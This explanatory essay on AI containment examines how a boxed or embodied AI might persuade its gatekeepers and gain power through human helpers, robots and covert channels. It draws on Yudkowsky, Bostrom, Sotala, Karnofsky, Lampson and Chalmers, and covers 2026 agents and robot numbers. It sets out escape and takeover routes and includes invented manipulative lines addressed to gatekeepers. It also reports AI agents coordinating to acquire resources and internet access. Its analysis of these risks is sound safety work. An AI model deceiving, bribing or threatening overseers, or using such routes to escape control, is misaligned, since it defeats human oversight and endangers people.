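# How a confined AI could gain power through physical contact with people and through persuasion

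## What a boxed AI is and what it would need from people

A boxed AI is an AI that runs on isolated hardware, with only a few ways to affect the outside world, all chosen by its keepers. Containment means both the measures that keep it there and the research on those measures. The aim is to get useful work out of a system that nobody yet trusts. The machine has no network connection, and people read what the AI writes and decide what to do about it. Many containment researchers think these people are the weakest part of the setup. An AI that can talk to them might persuade them to free it or to act for it outside. An embodied AI, which has a physical body such as a robot in a space shared with people, would have further ways to affect them.

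Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, summarized the dispute in 2002 in a short dialogue between two people. The first would keep an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they were convinced that it was safe. The second grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a person, but says a more intelligent one would just convince the programmers to let it out, however good the box, because "humans are not secure". The first can't imagine being persuaded, since a person can always say no to whatever the machine writes, but the second replies that the AI would make the person want to say yes.

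The two speakers agree about weak systems but disagree about refusal. The first thinks a person can decide in advance to refuse and then stick to it, while the second thinks a long enough conversation with a clever enough partner can change the person's resolve. The speakers are invented, so their dialogue can't settle who is right. Yudkowsky wrote it as the preface to a role-playing game meant to test the question.

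The gatekeeper is the person who talks to a boxed AI and has the power to release it or widen its access. Yudkowsky's rules give the gatekeeper both the physical ability and the recognised right to let the AI out. A real laboratory would probably split these between different people. A director might hold the authority but never speak to the machine, while a night janitor with a cellphone (Yudkowsky's example) could let it out without any authority. The rules exclude the janitor by default because they address a narrower claim, that text alone could persuade someone who is entitled to refuse and has firmly decided to.

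### The price of a sealed box

The people confining an AI can limit how it communicates with them. An oracle AI, for example, is designed only to answer questions, and a very strict one might answer only yes or no. Even showing people text "poses some risk", according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. An oracle with its own goals could also have reasons to escape, since it might then get more computing power and some control over which questions people ask it.

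Closing the channel completely would be easy, but it would make the AI useless. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete. That AI would be safe, but it would never cure a disease or design an engine. They then suppose that the AI is allowed to talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that it will produce new technology through her. Alice must carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, because no human could have worked them out, so the AI can in effect act in the physical world through her.

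In this example the AI can act on the world through Alice without ever leaving the box or asking her for its freedom. This makes Alice an escape channel, a route by which a boxed AI could affect the world in ways its keepers did not authorise. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that keepers lose the safety of a box as soon as they make any use of what is inside it. That seems too strong as a general rule, because people can check some answers without trusting whoever supplied them. For example, a small program can verify a long mathematical proof line by line, whether or not its author was honest. But the argument does hold for work that is valuable precisely because nobody can check it, such as the inventions beyond human understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

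### Why an AI would want anything from a gatekeeper

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with some other goal. Staying in operation, gaining resources, and gaining freedom of action help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Similarly, a machine whose only task is to solve a very hard mathematical problem has a use for more computers.

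A boxed AI can be switched off by its keepers, has only the hardware they gave it, and can act only through the channels they left open. The box is therefore an obstacle to almost any ambitious goal the AI might have, and the gatekeeper is the only part of that obstacle the AI could persuade.

The argument is about what would be useful to an AI, and it doesn't establish that a particular system plans that far ahead. An AI with a short, bounded task might gain nothing by leaving. Builders may also be able to weaken the incentive. Russell and his collaborators showed that a machine can have good reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what its users want and treats their decisions as evidence of what they want.

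Concern about a boxed AI escaping assumes that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI with exactly the goals its keepers intended would not work against them to get out. Experiments on persuasion therefore address only half of the concern, because they can measure how well an AI persuades people but not whether any AI would try to persuade them for its own purposes.

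### How much power is at issue

An AI that escapes its box still has to gain power. Writers on the subject most fear that it would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, quotes that definition and illustrates it with what he calls the classic takeover. In this scenario, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers and improves itself very quickly. It escapes to the internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and then attacks humanity so severely that people can no longer influence what it does.

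Bostrom's definition is demanding, and it oddly excludes some catastrophes. An AI that destroyed most of humanity and perished in the same attack would not meet it, because the AI would not have achieved domination. Sotala therefore adds a weaker term, major strategic advantage, for a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. In his example, many groups build misaligned AIs that are not enormously capable. Each AI reasons that some rival may be stronger and that its own slim chance of success will shrink if it waits. Several of them break out and do catastrophic damage before people contain them, but none ends up ruling the world.

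The weaker standard changes what an AI would have to be good at. It need not outdo people at everything; Sotala argues that a few "crucial capabilities" might be enough, and he names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. Social manipulation actually turns up twice in his scheme, once as a way for an AI to get out of confinement and once as a source of power for an AI that is already out. The published chapter, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, takes its title from the idea that there are many separate routes to disaster and that any one of them would do. On that view a keeper who has blocked one route has not dealt with the rest. (The scenarios are illustrations, though, and a long list of routes adds little to the danger if each is very improbable.)

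Evidence that an AI can get some people to do harmful things is therefore much stronger evidence that it could gain a major strategic advantage than that it could gain a decisive one. Getting from influence over a few people to control of the world takes many more steps, and each needs its own argument.

### Ways to move a gatekeeper

Persuasion, in the broadest sense, is changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. Discussions of boxing tend to treat several means of persuasion as one, though they work differently and call for different defences. The lines in the table are invented, and each is addressed to a gatekeeper.

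| Means | What it relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | True reasons that the gatekeeper can examine | "Here is the safety proof for the new connection. Check every step." |
| Manipulation | Deception, pressure or a person's weaknesses | "You couldn't save your brother. You could save someone else's tonight." |
| Deception | A false belief | "Your director approved my release this morning." (No one did.) |
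| Bribery | A reward for breaking a duty | "Open the connection and I will make you rich." |
| Threats | Fear of harm | "Leave me in here and I will ruin you when I get out." |
| Social engineering | A person's access to a secured system | "The disk is nearly full. Could you move these files to your laptop?" |

These categories overlap. Deception and threats are forms of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require either. The line about the brother exploits grief, and every word of it might be true. Social engineering means getting a person with access to a secured system to act against its security, as the gatekeeper does by moving the files without deciding to release anything. The term describes a result, so any of the other means might bring it about. Bribes and threats are weaker when they come from a boxed AI, because it can't yet pay or punish anyone. Both depend on the gatekeeper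 believing that the AI will one day be free and will then carry out its promise or threat.

Yudkowsky made some of the same distinctions in the rules of his game. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper real money or send real thugs. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Within the fiction, the AI may lie and promise as much as it likes. These rules suit the strong claim that Yudkowsky wanted to examine, but a real AI would have no reason to follow them, because tricking the gatekeeper would free it just as well as persuading them.

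The gatekeeper's hardest task is telling honest argument from deception, because the two can look the same from the outside. Yudkowsky notes in his rules that even if the AI player is playing an honest AI, the gatekeeper has no way of knowing it. A gatekeeper who ignores all arguments is safe from false ones but will also ignore a true warning or a real cure. Weighing each argument on its merits takes good judgment, and the AI may be better at making arguments than the gatekeeper is at judging them.

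### Boxes and practice in late 2026

All of this assumes that somebody has put the AI in a box. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea that AI companies might do so "quaint". Sceptics used to tell them that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action, but companies have since worked hard to connect their systems to the internet and to people's email. Even during training, when a model has no internet access itself, it typically runs on computers that do.

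Consumers can now use AI agents, which, unlike ordinary chatbots, take actions for their users. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can send an email, book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It can also phone customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), so it can talk to people who never chose to use it.

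OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called Dots. Each has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots and Meta's Muse can both reach emails, logins and calendars, as Parvez (2026) points out in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

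More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure counts accounts rather than regular users. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

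Some parts of the old arrangement survive. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which is a little like a box. But Meta presents it as protection for the user's data, and the agent inside can still write to strangers. The user also keeps part of the gatekeeper's role, choosing which accounts to connect and approving certain steps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which the agent notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. But a gatekeeper was supposed to be suspicious, while these users have taken on an agent to save themselves trouble, and OpenAI advertises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask".

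In 2018, alongside escape, Sotala listed reasons why people might release an AI deliberately, and put economic benefit and competitive pressure first. He also described an AI that is officially confined but in practice makes the decisions. Its formal role is only to advise a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee will risk their job by going against it.

Nothing about Dots or Muse shows that either is misaligned, and an agent that can order groceries is very far from having a strategic advantage. The old question was whether an AI could persuade one wary person to give it access to the world. Agents now normally have access to people, because millions of users grant it for convenience, one account at a time, such as an email account. A misaligned agent would still need people for whatever it could not do itself, such as approving a large payment, opening a system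 that its user has no right to enter, or carrying an object across a room.

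## The argument that physical access to people could bring a decisive advantage

Writers who fear that a confined AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage seldom spell out every link between talking to one person and dominating the world. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. A plan to gain or keep power has to end in physical changes, because armies, power stations and computers are physical things.
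2. Software can't make those changes by itself, so it needs something to carry them out.
3. That something can be machinery already under computer control, robots, or people. People bring hands, money, legal standing and entry to places.
4. Each gain makes the next one easier, so a little help can grow into a lot of power.
5. Past some point, nobody can reverse the process.

The argument assumes a misaligned AI that plans well ahead, and covers only what that AI could achieve. It applies both to an AI with a body and to one that has only a text channel and must rely on whoever reads its messages.

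### Acting without a body

Most people would agree that power depends on physical things. Even an AI that wanted only to prove theorems would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people now supply. A government's power rests partly on soldiers' belief that other soldiers will obey orders, and that belief matters because it affects what the soldiers do.

Software also needs something else to act for it, though this is easy to overstate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses the word "affordances" for the range of actions open to an agent. Its example of an agent with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. The example is slightly wrong, since most people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, but the correction helps the argument. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby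 needed only that very narrow channel and one willing person to write a memoir, which he dictated by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet.

Bengio and colleagues say much the same about AI. A system in an isolated computer environment can still have some influence on the outside world, because it interacts with its operators. Internet access would give it many more ways to act, and they point out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. That comparison slightly overstates the AI's position. A chief executive can work from a laptop because thousands of employees already accept the executive's authority and expect to be paid. An AI that sends the same emails would first have to gain that authority or use someone else's.

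Bostrom calls the skill this takes social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, lists it as one of six "superpowers" in his book *Superintelligence*. The other five are improving one's own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants.

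Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was more persuasive than any living politician might still fall short, because it would be competing with all the world's politicians, advertisers and diplomats together. Evidence that an AI can out-argue an expert is therefore not evidence of a superpower in his sense. However, an AI would need far less ability than that to get one technician to help it.

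### What people could supply

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might never need robots. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of their book's online supplement, they suggest that a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. The AI could recruit them by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or by asking for help. They compare it to crime bosses who have run their empires from prison.

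This claim depends more on technology than on people. Two assistants can do only two people's work, so for their help to give the AI a decisive advantage, it would have to know how to make something whose effects spread without further help, and it would have to get the instructions nearly right with very few trials. An AI without that knowledge would need many more helpers.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, presents a version of the argument that doesn't assume AIs have superhuman knowledge. He assumes AIs about as capable as skilled remote workers and estimates how many there could be. If training the first one takes 10^30 computing operations and running a copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use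 that same amount of computing to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts that number at roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends heavily on those two assumed numbers. If training took only 10^26 operations and running a copy took as much computing power as assumed, the calculation would give about 30,000 copies. That is about as many skilled workers as a large company has, and they would need to earn money and rent a lot more hardware before they rivalled humanity in numbers. Karnofsky expects AIs to do this, but the extra step would give people a chance to notice.

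People could still switch off the servers, however many copies there were. To prevent this, the AIs in Karnofsky's argument would recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later on. The allies would rent servers and buy property, and the authorities would find the danger hard to detect because the property would officially belong to humans. In his account, the allies therefore help more by signing for the servers and property than by doing physical work.

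| What people have | Why an AI might want it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Laboratory work, repairs, construction | Robots, if they become skilled and common enough |
| Money | Hardware, materials, wages | Income from the AI's own work |
| Legal standing | Owning property, making contracts | Very little, while the law does not treat AIs as persons |
| Entry to places | Acting where strangers can't go | Machines that are already inside |

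Better robots would replace only the first of these. An AI with excellent robots might still want a person to own the building that housed them.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that many of the earliest and likeliest ways for an AI to take over would depend heavily on superhuman persuasion. Persuasion would matter most early on, while the AI still depended on what people were willing to do, because an AI with automated factories and its own weapons would have little need to persuade anyone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the same worry as one of the classic AI risk scenarios, but finds no evidence of such persuasive power outside experiments.

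Linch sets a much lower standard for "superhuman" persuasion than Bostrom does. The AI must be clearly better than the most persuasive people who have lived, on several important dimensions, but it doesn't need anything like hypnosis. A central example would be an AI better at politics than Bill Clinton. Linch's definition also excludes clumsy threats and simple payment, so a technician who helps the AI for money would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but not Linch's.

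After a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. The order matters because an AI that became a superhuman researcher first might have other means of gaining power, such as new technology, and would then rely less on persuasion.

### What a body adds, and the rule against manipulators

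A body would give an AI several advantages over a text channel. With text alone, it learns little beyond what people type, so it can't tell whether a human assistant followed its instructions or only said so. Cameras and microphones would let it check. With hands, it could do small jobs without explaining them to anyone. It could be in the room while people discussed a decision, instead of waiting for someone to open a terminal. It might also earn trust through physical help, such as lifting heavy loads or looking after a sick person, though this depends on how people respond to robots.

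Bodies also have drawbacks. People can see a robot, shut it in a room or take out its battery. A robot can be in only one place at a time, while a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once. A body would therefore add little for an AI that wanted a mass following, but it would help a great deal if the AI needed something done in a particular building.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on oracle AIs, that a boxed AI should have no manipulators, meaning robot arms or any other physical means of acting. One reason for such a rule is that the AI's keepers can read an answer, show it to colleagues and then decide to do nothing about it, whereas a movement has already changed something by the time anyone has judged it.

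An AI can also use manipulators to make better ones. Humans got from stone tools to factories with their hands and the things they made with them, which took a very long time mainly because they had to discover everything on the way. An AI that started with one arm, a workbench and a modern library could skip much of the discovery. An oracle loses very little usefulness if manipulators are banned, since it can answer questions without an arm.

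The three also warned that clever safeguards can become resources for the AI. If the keepers wire explosives to the computers to destroy them in an emergency, the room then contains explosives on an electrical circuit, next to a system that may understand circuits better than the keepers do. An armed robot guard would be worse, because it can physically act on its surroundings. A thick wall gives the AI much less to exploit. Keepers should therefore treat everything they add to the room, including safety equipment, as something the AI might one day use.

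The rule against manipulators can't remove people, however. Alice, the invented assistant, carries out steps she doesn't understand, and so does what a robot arm would have done. The rule therefore works best for an oracle whose answers people mostly read and rarely carry out.

### Robots in late 2026

How much an AI needs people for physical work depends on what robots can do and how many there are. A record 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, up 9% in a year, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). About 2 million are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one spot and repeat a programmed task. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age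 population at about 5 billion, so there is roughly one industrial robot for every thousand potential workers.

Professional service robots do work outside factory production, such as moving goods around a warehouse. Global shipments of these robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. Transport and logistics was the leading use, with 117,000 robots.

General-purpose robots are much rarer. The best-known kind is the humanoid, which is shaped roughly like a person so that it can use rooms and tools made for people. Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 in the same period of 2025, according to the research firm Smart Analytics Global, as reported by GDN Online (2026). The firm expects about 60,000 for the whole year and half a million by 2030. Half a million would be a tenth of the number of industrial robots already at work.

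Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a somewhat higher count. It reports that the Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids and had 31% of the market, which implies a total of around 22,500. By either count, the humanoids shipped worldwide in those six months would barely be enough to staff a few large factories.

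According to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide, and over 70% of the robots went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about half the year before. Two firms, AgiBot and Unitree, made three-quarters of the total. Because production is so concentrated, an AI that gained control of one company's software might reach thousands of robots at once, but only a few companies would have to cooperate to disable most of them.

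Shipment numbers are weak evidence of what robots can do. Unitree's main model sells well to researchers and schools. Galbot, which shipped more than 1,100 humanoids, has a pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan and is developing AI models that turn images and instructions into movements for factory work. Humanoids are moving beyond prototypes but still have to prove efficient in real workplaces, according to Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*.

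Yudkowsky and Soares think software now limits robots more than hardware does. If they are right, existing robots could become much more useful as soon as a better AI controlled them, and the number of robots would be a poor measure of what they could do. But better software would not increase that number. In late 2026, an AI would still have to get people to do most physical jobs in most places.

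The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests, in Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, that an AI might coach unskilled workers through each task until there are enough good robots. Because the AI would supply the skill, it could draw on a far larger pool of people than if it had to recruit trained engineers.

### Whether helpers would keep quiet

A plan that relies on people can fail because one of them reveals it. Crime bosses who give orders from prison show that a confined person can direct others, but many bosses were imprisoned because a helper cooperated with prosecutors. John Gotti, head of the Gambino crime family in New York, was sentenced to life in 1992 after his second-in-command, Salvatore Gravano, testified against him.

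The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of helpers. If, for illustration, each helper had a 1% chance of exposing the plan in a given year, independently of the others, ten helpers would keep the secret for a year about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely varies with the task, but any fixed rate would make a large conspiracy much more likely to be exposed than a small one. This favours the version with a couple of assistants over the one with many recruits.

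The usual reply is that helpers can't expose what they don't know. Karnofsky allows for unwitting helpers as well as allies. A person who rents out server space or assembles a component may think it is an ordinary job, since ordinary companies hire people for such work every day. But unwitting workers may refuse or ask questions when a task becomes strange or plainly illegal. The AI would have to divide an extraordinary plan into pieces that each looked ordinary, which may be impossible for some plans.

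Binder (2026) offers another reason to expect loyalty. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, he argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. An AI might be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person. Helpers recruited this way wouldn't later discover that the AI had cheated them, so they would have less reason to turn on it.

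Binder's point works well for the early stages, when the exchange might be as harmless as useful advice in return for computing time, but badly for the last stage. Once an AI's success would take away its helpers' own freedom or lives, helping is no longer in their interest, and the AI has to deceive them about how the plan ends. A helper who learned the truth would have a very strong motive to tell others. However, Bengio and colleagues mention people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and such a person could know the whole plan and still help.

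### How fast small gains could grow

An AI could clearly use some kinds of power to gain more. For example, it could rent hardware, run more copies of itself, and use the money they earn to rent more hardware. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly bring the number of AIs into the billions. But this process happens almost entirely inside computers, and a plan to dominate the world has to extend beyond them.

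Experiments and construction take time, and intelligence can shorten only part of it. A cell culture doesn't grow faster because a cleverer person designed the experiment. But a better designer would need fewer experiments and could replace some with simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares point to recent progress in robotics that came from training AIs in sped-up simulations. That works when people already understand the relevant physics, as they do for a walking machine. It should work less well in parts of biology where nobody yet knows what to simulate.

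The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the general link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to us with our relation to mice. Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but haven't taken over the world. The example shows that extra intelligence needn't bring extra power, but an AI might still gain a lot of power from it, since it could start with the accumulated knowledge of a technological civilisation.

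Organisations change slowly too, and Jake Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that people underestimate how slowly, particularly in the military. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even with complete control of the internet and the power grid.

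Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader form of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, an AI that depended on institutions to build things for it would have to wait for them, and people would have more time to notice problems.

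Kokotajlo expects much faster progress. He thinks that once a lack of physical means holds superintelligent AIs back, they would put resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. Because cars and robots share many components, car factories could switch to making robots, much as factories switched to military goods in wartime.

The wartime record only partly supports a timetable of months. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in 1941, with US government backing, but did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Superintelligent planners would presumably avoid some of Ford's mistakes, but they would still have to obtain machine tools and materials and persuade the factories' owners. A conversion on that scale would also be impossible to hide, so it could go ahead only if governments and companies wanted the robots and trusted the AIs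 that ran them.

People may well give that trust without any secret plan to win it. In Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario, companies and governments hand over one function after another because it is profitable, until they depend on AIs for most decisions. Slow organisational change would delay this outcome but wouldn't prevent it. The scenario also requires very little persuasion, since the people involved are pursuing their own interests. Whether they could later take the functions back is a separate question.

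### Who could still stop it

An AI that had gathered money, property and helpers would still have much less power than a large state. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will use AI to take control of humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Routes led by the head of an AI company make up only about 8 percentage points of this, mainly because its government could notice the company's growing power and step in. These are partly gut estimates, and they concern human power grabs. But a misaligned AI that tried to build up power through companies and property would face the same obstacle, and would also have no legal protection.

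Rival AIs might also prevent an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, which *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) calls "AI enforcement." The rivals must be both able and motivated to do this, and a fast first mover might get ahead of them. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs won't protect humans if the AIs cooperate and share goals that differ from ours. Cooperation among AIs is no longer purely theoretical. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to acquire resources and internet access, though doing so is very different from sharing a long-term plan against humanity.

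Steckler describes three ways an AI might overcome armed forces. It could take control of their weapons, build its own, or get leaders to order their forces not to resist. He thinks the first is unlikely because people operate most military equipment and keep it off the internet. Even the "AI-enabled" drones now in service need crews to switch them on or launch them. Building its own weapons would delay the AI.

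The third depends most directly on influence over people, though it doesn't require winning an argument with a soldier. Linch counts changing what people expect of one another as a form of persuasion, and gives the example of generals who come to believe that all the other generals support a coup. Each then has a reason to go along, which makes the belief true. An order to stand down could work in a similar way. But generals can telephone one another, and might find out that the belief is false.

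An AI also might not need to defeat anybody. Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters" with enough destructive power and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. People would know that the AIs there were gathering resources and wanted autonomy but might not grasp the scale of the threat. An AI seems more likely to become hard to remove this way than by conquest. But it wouldn't yet have a decisive strategic advantage, because a government that tolerates a small hostile territory still governs everywhere else.

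Sotala adds that even a failed attempt could do lasting harm. Damage from one out-of-control AI might leave institutions less able to coordinate a defence against the next one. On this argument, an irreversible outcome could also come about without any single AI succeeding at every stage.

### How likely the whole chain is

Steckler's overall objection is that a takeover needs many unlikely things to happen together. He grants that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks the combination makes the worst scenarios improbable. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all five would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

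Barrett and Baum also use a fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to cause a failure. The kind of catastrophe they model occurs only if all six conditions at the top of the tree are met, including that people create a self-improving AI, that containment fails, and that nothing deters the AI from acting. Lower down, however, most of the branches are alternatives, and any one of them is enough. Containment fails, for instance, if the AI persuades its gatekeepers or if its builders never contained it.

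Sotala's point about separate routes to disaster applies within each step. More routes through a step make that step more likely, but the AI still has to complete every step. The steps also aren't independent. An AI capable enough to recruit helpers without being noticed would probably also be better than average at hiding their work and planning around delays. Multiplying five separate guesses, each made with a mediocre AI in mind, would therefore underestimate a very capable AI's chance of success.

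Estimates differ widely as a result. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the alignment researcher of that name, Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at 1 in 3 if nothing slows development. This is his estimate for the existence of such a system, not for a takeover. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, thinks humans could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Nearly all of Steckler's obstacles lie outside the data centre, so the two disagree mainly about how far capability alone can make up for a lack of physical means.

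Most of the uncertainty lies in the last two steps. It is fairly clear that power needs physical means and that people can supply them. It is much less clear that an AI could turn a few helpers into large-scale power before one of them talked or the project took so long that it was discovered, and least clear that the AI could then hold that power against governments that had noticed. The step from software to people is uncertain for a different reason. It depends on how readily a person with reason to be suspicious would help, which experiments can at least begin to measure.

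## The escape channels that containment research describes

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrustworthy programs decades before anyone built an AI that could hold a conversation. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem and discussed it for computers that several people share. For example, a company might rent a program to calculate its taxes and run it on confidential financial data. The program could calculate the taxes correctly but also send the data to the program's owner. The company would probably never notice the leak, whereas a wrong result would at least leave evidence.

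Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program can use storage, writing the data somewhere the program's owner can read it later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill the owner has to receive anyway, and hide a message in the amount charged. It can also use a covert channel, one that nobody meant to carry information at all. For example, a program that works in bursts makes the computer slow down and speed up, and another program running at the same time could read those changes as a code. This may be very slow, but Lampson noted that suitable encoding will get a message through as long as the program has some effect on the computer's speed.

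Lampson's simplest remedy, total isolation, bars the confined program from calling any other program. He thought this impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. A more workable rule lets the customer fix in advance everything that outsiders will see, including the bill. The operating system then enforces those limits, slowing the program down if necessary. Because enforcement can take substantial resources, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept a small leak: limiting how much information the channel can carry. A restricted bill might reveal only a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit answers a single yes-or-no question.

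These rules deliberately let the program send its customer anything, because the customer already owns the data. With a boxed AI, the gatekeeper takes the customer's place, and containment researchers worry about what the AI tells the gatekeeper. However, Lampson's program has an accomplice outside who knows the code and is waiting for the message. An AI that has never been outside would first have to persuade someone to become its accomplice.

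### Advice from a prisoner

Twenty years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that a confined machine could escape by giving useful answers. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought the prisoner, given several years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

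At that ratio, the prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds that pass outside. But it also waits almost two years for a reply that takes the captors one minute to type. Speed gives the prisoner more time to plan but no more chances to learn how the captors react, and a plan for influencing particular people probably needs some of that information. Vinge himself doubted that speed was enough for the more extreme kinds of superintelligence, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

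Vinge's captors are in the same position as Alice, the invented assistant who carries out steps she doesn't understand. They follow the advice because it seems to serve their own purposes, so a firm decision never to release the prisoner doesn't protect them.

### Why a leakproof box would be pointless

The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more hopeful about confinement. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, describes a plan to let AI develop inside a simulated world that people create and monitor. Chalmers called this the safest route to AI far beyond human intelligence. The simulation would contain no "red pills", named after the pill that lets a person leave the simulation in the film *The Matrix*.

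A year later, in *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called a leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI has to affect people to be useful or even interesting. At the very least, they have to observe it, and as soon as they do, information leaves the simulation and affects them. A simulation that nobody could observe would leak nothing, but there would be no reason to run it.

He then pointed out that the observers can also let the AI out. They would presumably have some way to connect it to the internet or give it a body, because many of the benefits of advanced AI depend on such access. An AI that could talk to them might describe the diseases it could cure and the lives it could save in the coming days. An AI that couldn't talk but had read human writing might still work out how its observers think, then behave in whatever way would make them want to release it. Chalmers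 concluded that information must not leak in either. The observers should not talk to the AI or give it texts, and they should avoid design quirks that would reveal that somebody built its world.

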